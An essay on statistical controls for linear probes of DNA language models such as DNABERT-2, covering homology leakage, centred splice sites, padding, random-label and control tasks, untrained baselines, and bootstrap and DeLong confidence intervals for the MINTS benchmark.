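Splitting the training and test sets by chromosome can still leave related sequences in both. The genome contains paralogues, which are genes that arose as copies of one another, and pseudogenes, which resemble working genes but no longer produce a protein. It also contains more than a million copies of a repeat called Alu, which is about 300 bases long. Alu copies make up roughly a tenth of the genome, so some of the 300-base negatives in the promoter tasks probably consist largely of Alu. A probe that labels Alu as "not a promoter" will classify these correctly on any chromosome, even if it detects no features of promoters.

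*Detecting and avoiding homology-based data leakage in genome-trained sequence models* points out that even a completely overfit model with no understanding of gene regulation can predict the activity of sequences that resemble its training data. In *Characterizing homology-induced data leakage and memorization in genome-trained sequence models*, a talk on a later version of that work, Rafi reports that three kinds of model, with inputs of 200 to about 196,000 bases, did better on test sequences that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the training data than on those in between. Homology can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Rafi suggests that the models memorise near-copies and apply general rules to distant sequences, but at intermediate similarity they recall training examples whose function has since diverged.

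The software from this project, hashFrag, uses BLAST, a standard tool for finding similar sequences, to compare the test set with the training set. Its *Basic usage* describes three ways to handle similar sequences, which are removing the test sequences that resemble training data, scoring the test set separately by degree of similarity, and building a new split. hashFrag uses an alignment score of 60 as its threshold for similarity, based on comparisons between sequences with shuffled dinucleotides.

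Scoring by similarity seems the best option for stored activations, because it requires neither a new split nor another run of the DNA model. *Refnd* (2026) gives the example of a linear model that predicts how well short protein fragments kill microbes. On a randomly split test set, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.631 for fragments at least 80% identical to some training example, and at 0.448 for those at most 50% identical to any training example. The overall score mostly reflected the more similar fragments, which outnumbered the less similar ones by more than six to one.

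For a stricter test, the researcher makes a new split by linking similar sequences into groups and assigning each whole group to either the training set or the test set. If sequence A resembles B and B resembles C, all three stay together even if A and C have little in common. A large gene family can therefore end up entirely in one set, which reduces the variety of the training data.

In *mRNABench*, Shi, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used linear probes on frozen models, including DNABERT-2, to compare random splits with splits that held out chromosomes, clusters of sequences with similar k-mer frequencies, or groups of paralogous genes (splitting by homology). Their tasks concern messenger RNA, the finished RNA copy of a gene. None of the three alternatives to random splitting lowered the scores on every task. Splitting by k-mers had more effect than splitting by homology for predicting which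 proteins bind an RNA, probably because short motifs determine much of the binding. Splitting by homology had more effect for predicting a gene's function and where its protein ends up in the cell, since related genes tend to do similar things.

Homology doesn't always inflate a score. *Deep and Probabilistic Models for Gene Regulatory Network Inference* (2026) found that homology-aware splits made no material difference to a model that predicts gene regulation in yeast. But with related genes kept apart, the model's area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.03, compared with 0.01 for guessing, so there was little room for a stricter split to lower the score.

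For splice sites, some developers combine both precautions. *OpenSpliceAI provides an efficient modular implementation of SpliceAI* describes testing on human chromosomes 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, after removing pseudogenes from the test set and filtering out paralogues. The MINTS README mentions no homology filter. Related genes may therefore raise the MINTS splice scores somewhat, though probably less for a probe with 769 parameters and 30,000 training examples than for a deep network.

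### A splice site always in the centre

Even with a perfect split, the splice site's position within the window remains a possible clue, because the site is at the centre of every positive window in the benchmark.

About 99% of human donor sites begin with GT. At a random place in the genome, the next two letters are GT about 5% of the time. If the negatives are random in this respect, a rule that checks only the two letters at the centre has an AUROC of

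0.5 + (0.99 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.97

The same rule with AG would reach about 0.96 on acceptors. Both figures are well above the DNABERT-2 probes' scores in MINTS. But the rule is useless for finding splice sites in a genome, because it would flag about one position in 20.

This calculation calls for caution because the raw-token baseline of Dalla-Torre and colleagues did poorly on acceptors, even though it kept the tokens in order. The token encoding may have hidden the individual letters from the classifier, or many of the negatives may also have AG at the centre. Counting the central letters of the negatives would show which explanation is right.

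The MINTS probes probably can't use the central position much, because neither DNABERT-2's input vectors nor mean pooling preserves a token's position. The model's layers could still compute roughly how far a token is from the ends of the input, because attention depends on distance and the input has special tokens at both ends. But token lengths vary, so the central base falls at different token numbers in different sequences. The gap between the probe scores and 0.97 also suggests that the averaged vector retains little information about the centre. The risk that a classifier uses the central position is greater if it receives all token vectors in order, or if the model's position vectors mark the centre directly.

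A researcher can test for this cue in two ways, both of which require running the DNA model again. The first is to cut new windows in which the splice site lies at a random distance from the centre. If the original probe scores much lower on these windows but a new probe trained on windows of the same kind does not, the original relied on the central placement. The second is to choose negatives with a GT at the centre that is not a splice site, which reduces the two-letter rule to an AUROC of about 0.5. These negatives also make the task more like the one a cell performs.

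### Length and padding

Sequences of different lengths create another clue. If the positives were 300 bases long and the negatives 250, a classifier could separate them by length alone. Padding tokens can carry the same clue, since shorter sequences get more of them. If the average mistakenly includes the padding, it becomes

z = (1 − π) z_real + π h_pad

where π is the share of padding, z_real the average over the real tokens and h_pad the average padding vector. In a batch of 80-token inputs, a 60-token sequence has π = 0.25 and a 72-token sequence has π = 0.10. A linear probe can pick up this difference if h_pad lies in a direction where the real vectors vary little.

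All sequences within a MINTS task appear to have the same number of bases, but their token counts can still differ because DNABERT-2's tokenizer splits sequences made of common segments into fewer tokens. CpGs are rare in most of the genome, so promoters rich in CpGs may split into more and shorter tokens than other DNA. The amount of padding would then partly depend on composition. It is unclear from the README whether the average leaves out the padding. A logistic regression on the number of tokens alone would show how well token count predicts the label.

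### Promoters with their parts moved

These controls check whether position predicts the label. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* (April 2026) instead tests whether DNA models respond to position where it matters biologically. Its test set contains 650 promoter sequences in eight classes, each sequence 100 bases long. 250 are natural *E. coli* promoters and 400 are synthetic.

The main promoters of *E. coli* have two six-base boxes, about 35 and 10 bases before the start of the gene. A mutation that weakens the second box does less harm if the promoter also has an UP element, which works only upstream of the first box. The test includes 100 synthetic promoters with a weakened box and helper elements in the right places, and 50 scrambled controls that have the same bases but with the UP element downstream of the first box.

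In this comparison, the five models assigned the higher likelihood to the correct arrangement in 40% to 52% of cases, which is close to chance. A simple scoring model with about 100 parameters, which looks for each element in its expected place, got 98% right. A version that knew only the relative order and spacing of the elements got 92%. The sequences therefore contain the information needed to identify the correct arrangement, although both scoring models use the same rules that people used to design the sequences.

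The AT content of the background had a much larger effect, but the correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between AT content and likelihood come from only three of the five models. The paper puts the effect of composition in HyenaDNA at 46 times the effect of position, dividing a change of 21.0 in log-likelihood by one of 0.46. That ratio is too uncertain to take literally, because the 0.46 is the difference between two groups of 30 sequences, and the reported spread implies a standard error of about 1.0 if the groups are independent. The paper's claim that Evo 2 and Caduceus prefer the UP element in the wrong place needs more support for the same reason, since their differences were only 0.55 and 0.75. The main comparison also uses a small sample. With 50 scrambled controls, a preference of 48% has a 95% interval from about 34% to 62%, so a modest preference for the correct arrangement is still possible.

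The choice of species is a more serious limitation. HyenaDNA and the tested version of Nucleotide Transformer were trained on the human genome, which has no promoters of this bacterial type, so they had little chance to learn the rule.

The test also measures likelihoods and doesn't include probes or DNABERT-2. A model may assign the same likelihood to two arrangements even if its activations differ between them, and some probes did depend on sequence order in the 6-mer shuffles. To test DNABERT-2 on human promoters, a researcher could move the TATA box, which normally lies about 30 bases upstream of the gene's start, to other places in the same sequences. The altered promoters would score lower if the probe had learned the arrangement, and about the same if it responded only to the presence of the motif.

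## Random labels and what a chance score proves

The earlier controls change the classifier's inputs, training set or test set. The random-label probe keeps all three and replaces the labels. In MINTS, its scores were close to 0.5 on all four tasks, which is mildly reassuring about the code but gives almost no information about promoters or splice sites.

### Shuffle, refit, score, repeat

1. Shuffle the training labels, so that each sequence keeps its activations but gets the label of some other sequence.
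2. Fit a new logistic regression with the same settings as before.
3. Score it on the test set.
4. Repeat with new shuffles, and report the mean and the spread of the scores.

The shuffled labels have no relation to the sequences. A probe can still fit some of them by memorising chance patterns in the training set, but those patterns don't help on new sequences, so any sound pipeline should score about 0.5.

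The earlier estimate for linear regression without regularisation implies that a probe would memorise enough random labels to reach an AUROC of about 0.73 on its training sequences in the TATA task, and about 0.59 in the other three tasks. Random labels could therefore expose a bug that made the code score probes on their training data.

The meaning of a chance score depends on which labels are used for scoring. If a researcher shuffles only the training labels, the probe is still scored against the real test labels. When the training classes are equal in size, every shuffle has an equally likely opposite in which all positives and negatives are swapped. Logistic regression gives the two shuffles the same weights with opposite signs, so if one scores 0.6, the other scores 0.4. The average over all shuffles is therefore exactly 0.5, whatever the activations contain, and even if the test set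 is a copy of the training set. A mean far from 0.5 after many runs would point to another kind of error, such as code that never passed the shuffled labels to the classifier.

To detect overlap between the training and test sets, the researcher has to shuffle the labels of the whole dataset before splitting it, and score the probe against the shuffled test labels. A sequence that ends up in both sets then has the same random label in both, so memorising it raises the score. This doesn't detect duplicates stored as separate entries, because each copy gets its own label. To detect those too, the researcher has to give identical sequences the same random label. The MINTS README doesn't state which version the author used.

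### The score falls to 0.5 for GC content too

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between labels and sequences, including those through GC content and position. A probe that uses only GC content might score 0.91 on the real promoter labels and 0.5 on random ones. A probe that detects a promoter motif would show the same drop, so the chance score can't distinguish between the two.

A restricted shuffle can test whether position alone explains a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes on text models. The probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the chain. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label. All 50 real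 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

For DNA, the researcher could sort the sequences into narrow GC bins and shuffle the labels within each bin. Only GC content and properties that vary with it would then predict the shuffled labels. If GC content is easy to read from the activations, a control probe trained on these labels should score close to the GC-only probe, at roughly 0.90 for promoters with a TATA box and 0.66 for splice donors in MINTS. The real probe's margin over this control measures the signal beyond GC content. Unlike the GC-only probe, the control fits 768 weights, as the real probe does, so the control and the real probe have the same estimation noise. The bins also preserve relationships between GC content and the labels that a single weight on GC content would miss.

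### The MINTS means and the missing spread

The table lists the random-label means from the README on Ecosyste.ms next to the standard error of a single score at chance, as calculated for the position-only probe.

| Task | Mean random-label AUROC | Distance from 0.5 | Standard error of one score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 0.4700 | −0.0300 | 0.040 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 0.5129 | +0.0129 | 0.016 |
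| Splice donors | 0.5064 | +0.0064 | 0.011 |
| Splice acceptors | 0.5005 | +0.0005 | 0.011 |

All four means lie within one standard error of 0.5. The README mentions an option for setting the number of runs, but not the number used or the spread of the scores. Without the spread, readers can't tell whether individual runs scored far from 0.5 and averaged out.

This can happen when one direction dominates the activations and the researcher scores against the real test labels. Fitting starts from zero weights and first moves them along

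Σ sᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)

where sᵢ is the shuffled label (+1 or −1), zᵢ the average activation vector of sequence i and z̄ the mean of these vectors. With random labels, the typical size of this sum in any direction is proportional to the spread of the activations in that direction. Suppose one direction has ten times the standard deviation of each of the other 767. Its weight will typically be ten times larger, and that weight multiplies activations that also vary ten times more. The direction then contributes 10,000 times as much variance to the scores as any other, or about 93% of the total.

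If that direction tracks GC content, nearly every random-label probe will rank the sequences by GC content, in ascending or descending order depending on the shuffle. On promoters, single runs would score around 0.9 or around 0.1. Two runs at 0.9 and two at 0.1 have a mean of 0.5, the same as four runs that each score 0.5.

Strong regularisation or early stopping preserves this pattern. A fully fitted regression with a weak penalty largely corrects for differences in spread, and single runs then deviate by only a few hundredths. Rescaling the activations first, as Datta and colleagues did using the training set's means and standard deviations, helps if one activation dominates, but helps less if the dominant direction spans many correlated activations.

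A blog post by Leung (2026), *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, may contain a real case. Leung trained linear probes on the text model Gemma 3 1B to separate positive from negative adjectives. At layer 3, the probe's accuracy on 48 held-out prompts was 1.000, which was 0.73 higher than that of a shuffled-label control. The control must therefore have been right only 27% of the time, about three standard errors below chance. Luck probably played a part, since layer 3 was the most extreme of 27 points in the network, but a control probe that ranked the prompts by sentiment in reverse would produce the same figure.

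*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports its controls more fully. It gives the range of the control means from ten label shuffles for each of three trained copies of a network. On its parity task, where chance is 0.5000, the means ranged from 0.4980 to 0.5020. The range of scores across individual runs would be even more useful.

### How many shuffles a p-value needs

The same reruns give a permutation test. If m is the number of random-label runs and b the number that score at least as high as the real probe, the p-value is

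p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labels are one more random arrangement, and each of the m + 1 arrangements is equally likely to produce the highest score. Because the count includes the real arrangement, 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator, so p can never be zero.

With five control runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the real probe scores 1.0 and every control scores 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 runs, 0.01 at least 99, and 0.001 at least 999. Each run is a logistic regression on stored activations, so 999 runs should be feasible.

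The ordinary version of this test would add little for MINTS. A TATA score of 0.9137 is already about ten standard errors above chance, so the label and activations are almost certainly related, and the test can't show why. With labels shuffled within GC bins, the same formula tests the hypothesis that the activations carry no information about the label beyond GC content. The result could be informative on promoters, where the margin over GC content is only 0.02 or 0.03.

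The test assumes that every assignment of the labels to the sequences was equally likely. Families of related sequences that share a label violate this assumption, and shuffling labels among individual sequences then makes the p-value too small. The researcher can instead shuffle labels among whole families if the families are similar in size.

### Control tasks: random labels that a probe can learn

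Random labels can also measure how much a probe can learn by itself, but only if they follow a rule that carries over to the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) built such labels for text in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary, and the word kept that tag everywhere it occurred in the training and test sets.

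A probe can learn this task by identifying the word from its activations and memorising the tag. The maximum score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
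|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the larger network score about the same on the real task, but the network learned arbitrary word labels almost as well as parts of speech, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the network with 1,000 units scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%).

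Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. The linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes there rely on it more.

Hewitt and Liang distinguish their control from labels drawn separately for each example, but later work often confuses the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question its own random answer from A to D and attributes any control accuracy above chance to the capacity of the probe. But a probe can't learn to predict such labels on held-out questions, so control accuracy should stay near 25% however powerful the probe is, and "selectivity" is then just accuracy minus chance.

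High selectivity against random labels is easy to misread, because GC content alone can produce it. The project page *E02 — Linear Probe* accepts random labels as a control task and treats a selectivity above 0.3 as a sign of genuine structure. In the worked example from the section on GC content, a cut-off on GC content alone classified 83% of sequences correctly. Its selectivity against random labels is 0.33, which is above that threshold.

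### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag seen in training or, for a new word, the most frequent tag. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorisation is part of knowing a language. They also reject the distinction between the representation encoding the property and the probe learning the task. If the aim is to measure how much information the activations hold about the label, the two are the same, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate.

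One proposed control compares the activations with a simplified version of the same input. In English, a word's part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, and one on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, left 0.39. BERT's gain was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. For DNA, the natural simplified input is the table of k-mer frequencies, which is what the k-mer baseline uses.

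Pimentel and colleagues' argument is convincing for anyone who wants to measure information. But a DNA model can only reformat the information in the sequence, so the useful thing for a linear probe to measure is how easy that information is to extract. They accept that this is a different question and leave it open. Selectivity is a rough measure of how easy the information is to extract.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that, because the tags are random, control accuracy must come from the probe alone. Its method scored 74.48% on a word-level control task, even though the paper's other experiments had suggested that the method was unusually selective. The activations contain the identity of the word, so a high control score partly reflects how easy that identity is to read.

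Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the control task and replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without a model. Both sides train the same probe on it, use the probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

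L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels of the next. If the relation between activations and labels is simple, the probe learns it from few examples and the code is short. Arbitrary labels remain expensive until the probe has memorised them.

On ELMo's input layer, a network with two hidden layers was more accurate on the control task's arbitrary tags (96.3%) than on the real task (93.7%). Description length gave the opposite ranking, with 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the control. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes on this layer, and accuracy favoured the control task for eight of them, while description length never favoured it.

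Description length accounts for memorisation, but it wouldn't show whether a probe relies on GC content. A rule that depends on a single direction in the activations is among the easiest to learn from a few examples, so GC content would produce a short code.

### Control tasks for DNA

A direct version of the control task gives each of DNABERT-2's 4,096 tokens a random label and probes single-token vectors. At the input layer, a linear probe has only 768 dimensions to fit these 4,096 labels. By the same estimate as for the training labels, least squares would get about 68% of the token types right, while a large network could learn nearly all of them.

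This doesn't suit MINTS, whose probes apparently use activations averaged over a whole sequence. For such probes, the researcher can instead assign a fixed random number to each of the 4,096 possible 6-mers and give a sequence a positive control label if the average over its 6-mers is above the training median. The rule is arbitrary but is the same for training and test sequences, and a probe on 6-mer frequencies could learn it almost perfectly.

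This control would measure how well a linear probe can read an arbitrary compositional rule from the activations. If a probe on DNABERT-2 scored 0.92 on such rules and 0.94 on promoters, the promoter score would be poor evidence that the model represents promoters in particular. If the probe scored 0.65 on the rules, promoters would be much easier to read than composition in general. The control should use many randomly drawn rules, because some will happen to track GC content.

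A second version assigns one random label to each family of related sequences and puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets. The probe can then beat chance only by recognising relatives. If 40% of the test sequences have a relative in the training set, the probe's accuracy can reach at most 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. A score near 0.5 would be good evidence that family resemblance can't explain the result on the real labels, while a score near 0.7 would mean that it might. Labels drawn separately for each sequence can't test whether the probe relies on family resemblance.

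### Untrained networks and the input layer

A random-label control also does not show whether pretraining contributed anything to the score. To test this, the researcher keeps the real labels and runs the same probe on a network with the same architecture and tokenizer but random weights. The difference between the pretrained network's score and the random network's score is how much pretraining added to linear readability.

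In text models, the difference between trained and untrained layers can be small. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on it reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech, against 97.2% and 96.6% for the two trained layers. Voita and Titov also kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. Accuracy on parts of speech was 91.3% for the word vectors alone, 95.7% with the random layers and 97.8% with the trained first layer. Random layers can evidently make information easier for a probe to read just by mixing neighbouring words.

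The closest result for DNA comes from LAMBDA, which compared an untrained DNABERT-2 (MCC 0.603) with the trained one (MCC 0.724). Pretraining helped, but the untrained model already reached most of the trained model's score.

Other recent work fine-tunes the networks. *DNA Language Models* (Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey, 2026) uses 28 datasets to compare DNABERT-2 with pretraining, DNABERT-2 without pretraining, and U-Net, a convolutional network. The table gives MCC × 100.

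| Tasks | DNABERT-2, pretrained | DNABERT-2, random start | U-Net, random start |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters | 77.37 | 54.29 | 81.20 |
| Splice sites | 84.99 | 55.53 | 84.77 |
| Protein binding (human) | 70.11 | 32.88 | 43.89 |
| Virus variants | 71.02 | 67.90 | 65.02 |
| All 28 datasets | 66.88 | 45.97 | 57.45 |

DNABERT-2 clearly depends on pretraining, except on the virus task. U-Net does not. Pretraining changed its overall score by less than half a point, and U-Net without pretraining matched the pretrained DNABERT-2 on splice sites. The pretrained DNABERT-2 scores appear to be those published with the model, so differences in the fine-tuning runs may account for part of the gap. Fine-tuning also changes all the weights, so these results measure how useful pretraining is as a starting point, not what the frozen activations contain.

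*Genomic Foundationless Models*, a paper from ICLR 2026, compared seven DNA models with randomly initialised versions of themselves on 52 tasks and found that the random versions were surprisingly strong baselines. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) offers an explanation. Unseen DNA is much harder to predict from its context than unseen text, so models trained to predict it don't learn to make confident predictions and make little use of the relations between tokens.

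But pretraining data does seem to affect frozen activations. Ledneva and colleagues found that an 86-million-parameter model trained on human DNA beat a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the DNA of bacteria and other prokaryotes by 0.231 in average MCC. The two models also differ in architecture, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between a trained model and an untrained copy of it.

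Probing the input layer provides a baseline that takes less compute. Leung's probe for positive and negative adjectives was already perfect on the input vectors, before the network had computed anything, and the shuffled-label control did not reveal this. Leung then made the label depend on both the adjective and whether "not" was present, so that neither word alone could predict it. Accuracy was then 0.500 at the input and rose to 1.000 by layer 8, so the layers had computed the information the probe used.

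The average of the input vectors depends only on token frequencies, so a probe trained on it is a compressed k-mer baseline. The gain in probe score from the input to layer 11 measures what the layers add beyond composition. Pretraining also produces the input vectors, so testing pretraining as a whole requires an untrained network.

MINTS stored activations at layers 0 and 11, but the README gives no probe scores for layer 0. Those activations would make a useful comparison, although they already include some context if "layer 0" means the output of the first layer. Testing an untrained DNABERT-2 requires a new pass over the sequences. The original run took 11 minutes to extract the activations, export the attention matrices and fit the probes for all four tasks, so several random initialisations would fit into an hour. An untrained score near 0.90 on promoters would be unsurprising, given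 how well GC content does alone. The result for splice sites is harder to predict. If the pretrained model scored much higher than the untrained one, that would be the first direct evidence in MINTS that pretraining made splice sites easier to decode.

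## Bootstrap confidence intervals and what they can decide

Every control compares two scores, and both would differ on another set of test sequences. On promoters with a TATA box, for example, the MINTS probe beats GC content by 0.0181 AUROC on only 212 sequences. A confidence interval shows how much a result could plausibly vary with the choice of test sequences. The README on Ecosyste.ms gives a 95% interval for each DNABERT-2 probe's score, but none for the difference between a probe and a control.

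### Resampling the test set

The MINTS intervals come from the bootstrap, which uses the test set as a substitute for the population it came from. The most common version, the percentile bootstrap, works like this:

1. Score every test sequence once with the trained probe.
2. Draw sequences from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
3. Compute the AUROC of this sample from the stored scores.
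4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

In the small example from the first section, three promoters scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, three non-promoters scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and the AUROC was 7/9. One bootstrap draw might contain the promoters 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 and the non-promoters 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an AUROC of 5/9. Another might leave out the non-promoter that scored 0.8, and the AUROC would be 1. With six sequences, the interval would be too wide to be useful.

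A draw of 212 from the TATA test set contains about 134 different sequences on average, some several times. The probe stays fixed across draws. The README lists options for the number of draws and the confidence level, but doesn't give the number of draws used for the published intervals.

| Task | Test sequences | AUROC | 95% interval | Standard error implied by the interval | Standard error by formula |
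|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 212 | 0.9137 | 0.8751–0.9475 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 1,372 | 0.9383 | 0.9253–0.9499 | 0.0063 | 0.0068 |
| Splice donors | 3,000 | 0.8954 | 0.8839–0.9060 | 0.0056 | 0.0060 |
| Splice acceptors | 3,000 | 0.8847 | 0.8723–0.8959 | 0.0060 | 0.0062 |

The implied standard error is half the interval's width divided by 1.96. The last column is an independent check that requires only the AUROC and the class sizes.

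### Checking the intervals with a formula

The formula comes from Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a paper on judging medical images. For an AUROC of A with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, it is

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ n₀) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. One can count both in the data or approximate them by

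Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

The approximation assumes exponentially distributed scores. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions give nearly the same standard error, and that the exponential assumption gives a slightly larger one when A is above 0.8.

For the TATA task, suppose each class has 106 sequences. With A = 0.9137, Q₁ is 0.841, Q₂ is 0.872 and A² is 0.835, so the standard error is 0.0204, compared with the 0.018 implied by the MINTS interval. The formula gives a slightly higher standard error on all four tasks, as expected from the approximation, so the published intervals look sound for what they measure.

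The Q₁ and Q₂ terms account for the dependence between pairs in an AUROC. The TATA test set has 106 × 106 = 11,236 pairs but only 212 sequences, so one badly scored promoter can put many pairs in the wrong order. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.0026, almost eight times too small.

The TATA interval also extends further below the score (0.0386) than above it (0.0338). Hanley and McNeil saw the same skew towards 0.5 in simulations, and it grows as the AUROC approaches 1. The percentile bootstrap reproduces this skew, while a symmetric interval of ±1.96 standard errors can't.

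### An interval far above 0.5

All four intervals lie far above 0.5, so the activations are associated with the labels, but GC content alone would pass the same test. Its AUROC of 0.8956 on the TATA task has a standard error of about 0.022 by the formula, which gives an interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.94. Checking only whether an interval excludes 0.5 therefore can't distinguish a language model's activations from a count of Gs and Cs.

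An interval for the difference in score between the probe and a control is more useful. If it excludes zero, the test set is large enough to show that one classifier scores higher than the other. Otherwise, the comparison is unresolved.

Let s₁ be the standard error of the probe's AUROC and s₂ that of the control's. The standard error of the difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂)

where r is the correlation between the two AUROCs from one possible test set to another. It is usually positive, because both classifiers score the same sequences. A test set that happens to contain many GC-poor promoters will lower the score of the GC-only probe, and also that of an activation probe that partly relies on GC content. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives a table for finding r from the correlation between the two sets of scores, assuming that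 the scores are normally distributed.

The MINTS README doesn't report that correlation, so the following table shows the gap over GC content for three assumed values of r.

| Task | Gap over GC content | 95% interval, r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Promoters with a TATA box | 0.0181 | −0.041 to 0.078 | −0.024 to 0.060 | −0.001 to 0.037 |
| Promoters without a TATA box | 0.0295 | 0.009 to 0.050 | 0.015 to 0.044 | 0.022 to 0.037 |

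With r = 0.5, the TATA gap has a standard error of about 0.02 and is unresolved. The gap for promoters without a TATA box has a standard error of about 0.008, so it is nearly four standard errors from zero, and it remains resolved even with r = 0. This gap is slightly larger, but it is resolved mainly because its test set is more than six times as large.

An r of 0.5 may be too low. Under the model used for the GC-only baseline, the probe recovers GC content perfectly and adds one independent signal. For the TATA task, r would then be about 0.9 and the gap would be just under two standard errors from zero, so a confidence interval from the actual resampled scores could include or exclude zero.

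The 212 sequences can't distinguish between no extra signal from DNABERT-2 and a strong one, so an unresolved gap isn't evidence that the model adds nothing. At the upper end of the interval for r = 0.5, the probe's AUROC would be 0.956, which under the same model would require an independent signal with an AUROC of about 0.88. For promoters without a TATA box, the corresponding range for the extra signal is about 0.70 to 0.85. That signal could still be CpG frequency or another aspect of composition.

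On the splice tasks, the gaps of 0.24 and 0.25 are about 20 standard errors from zero even with r = 0. With 3,000 test sequences, a comparison with a k-mer baseline would be unresolved only if the baseline came within about 0.02 of the probe. The test set is therefore large enough, but the splice-site claim still lacks the right baseline.

### The paired bootstrap

These calculations assume equal class sizes, an approximate formula for each standard error, a value for r and a symmetric interval. A paired bootstrap needs none of these assumptions, but it requires the probe's score and the GC content of every test sequence. For each random draw, the researcher computes both AUROCs on the same sequences and records the difference, which is the only step that differs from the ordinary bootstrap. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form the interval.

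In the small example, suppose the promoters with scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 have GC contents of 62%, 48% and 55%, and the non-promoters with scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 have 58%, 41% and 45%. GC content then has an AUROC of 7/9, the same as the probe. In the draw where the probe fell to 5/9, GC content also falls to 5/9, because the non-promoter that appears twice is hard for both to rank correctly. The difference between the two AUROCs is therefore zero in both the original sample and this draw. Resampling separately for each classifier would lose this shared variation and make the interval for the difference too wide whenever r is positive.

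Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, use a paired bootstrap to measure how much setting a single row of weights to zero harms a model. Each of the 5,000 draws uses the same indices to select results from the intact and the altered model. In one experiment on GENERator, a model that generates DNA, removing one row raised the average loss from 6.385 to 8.754. Removing the row's contribution everywhere except at the start of the sequence left the loss at 6.386. The share of the damage avoided was 0.9996, with an interval of 0.998 to 1.002 from only 100 stretches of DNA. Pairing makes the estimate this precise because, although some stretches are much harder to predict than others, largely the same ones are hard in every condition.

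Their work on DNABERT-2 also shows how the bootstrap behaves with few units. They resampled whole batches, 16 in total with 16 sequences each, instead of single sequences. In one analysis, they predicted the damage from removing several rows at once, and allowing for interactions between pairs of rows reduced the prediction error by 54.7%. The bootstrap interval ran from 15.0% to 56.1%, so the estimate is almost at its upper end. This asymmetry suggests that a few batches strongly influence the result, and the interval's exact limits deserve little trust.

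### DeLong's test

DeLong's test answers the same question without random draws. For each positive, the researcher finds the share of negatives that the probe ranks below it, and subtracts the share that GC content ranks below it. Call the result aᵢ. For each negative, bⱼ is the share of positives that the probe ranks above it minus the share that GC content ranks above it. The mean of the aᵢ equals the difference between the two AUROCs, as does the mean of the bⱼ, and the standard error of that difference is

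√( var(a) / n₁ + var(b) / n₀ )

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score. Subtracting within each sequence already accounts for the correlation r, so r doesn't appear in the formula.

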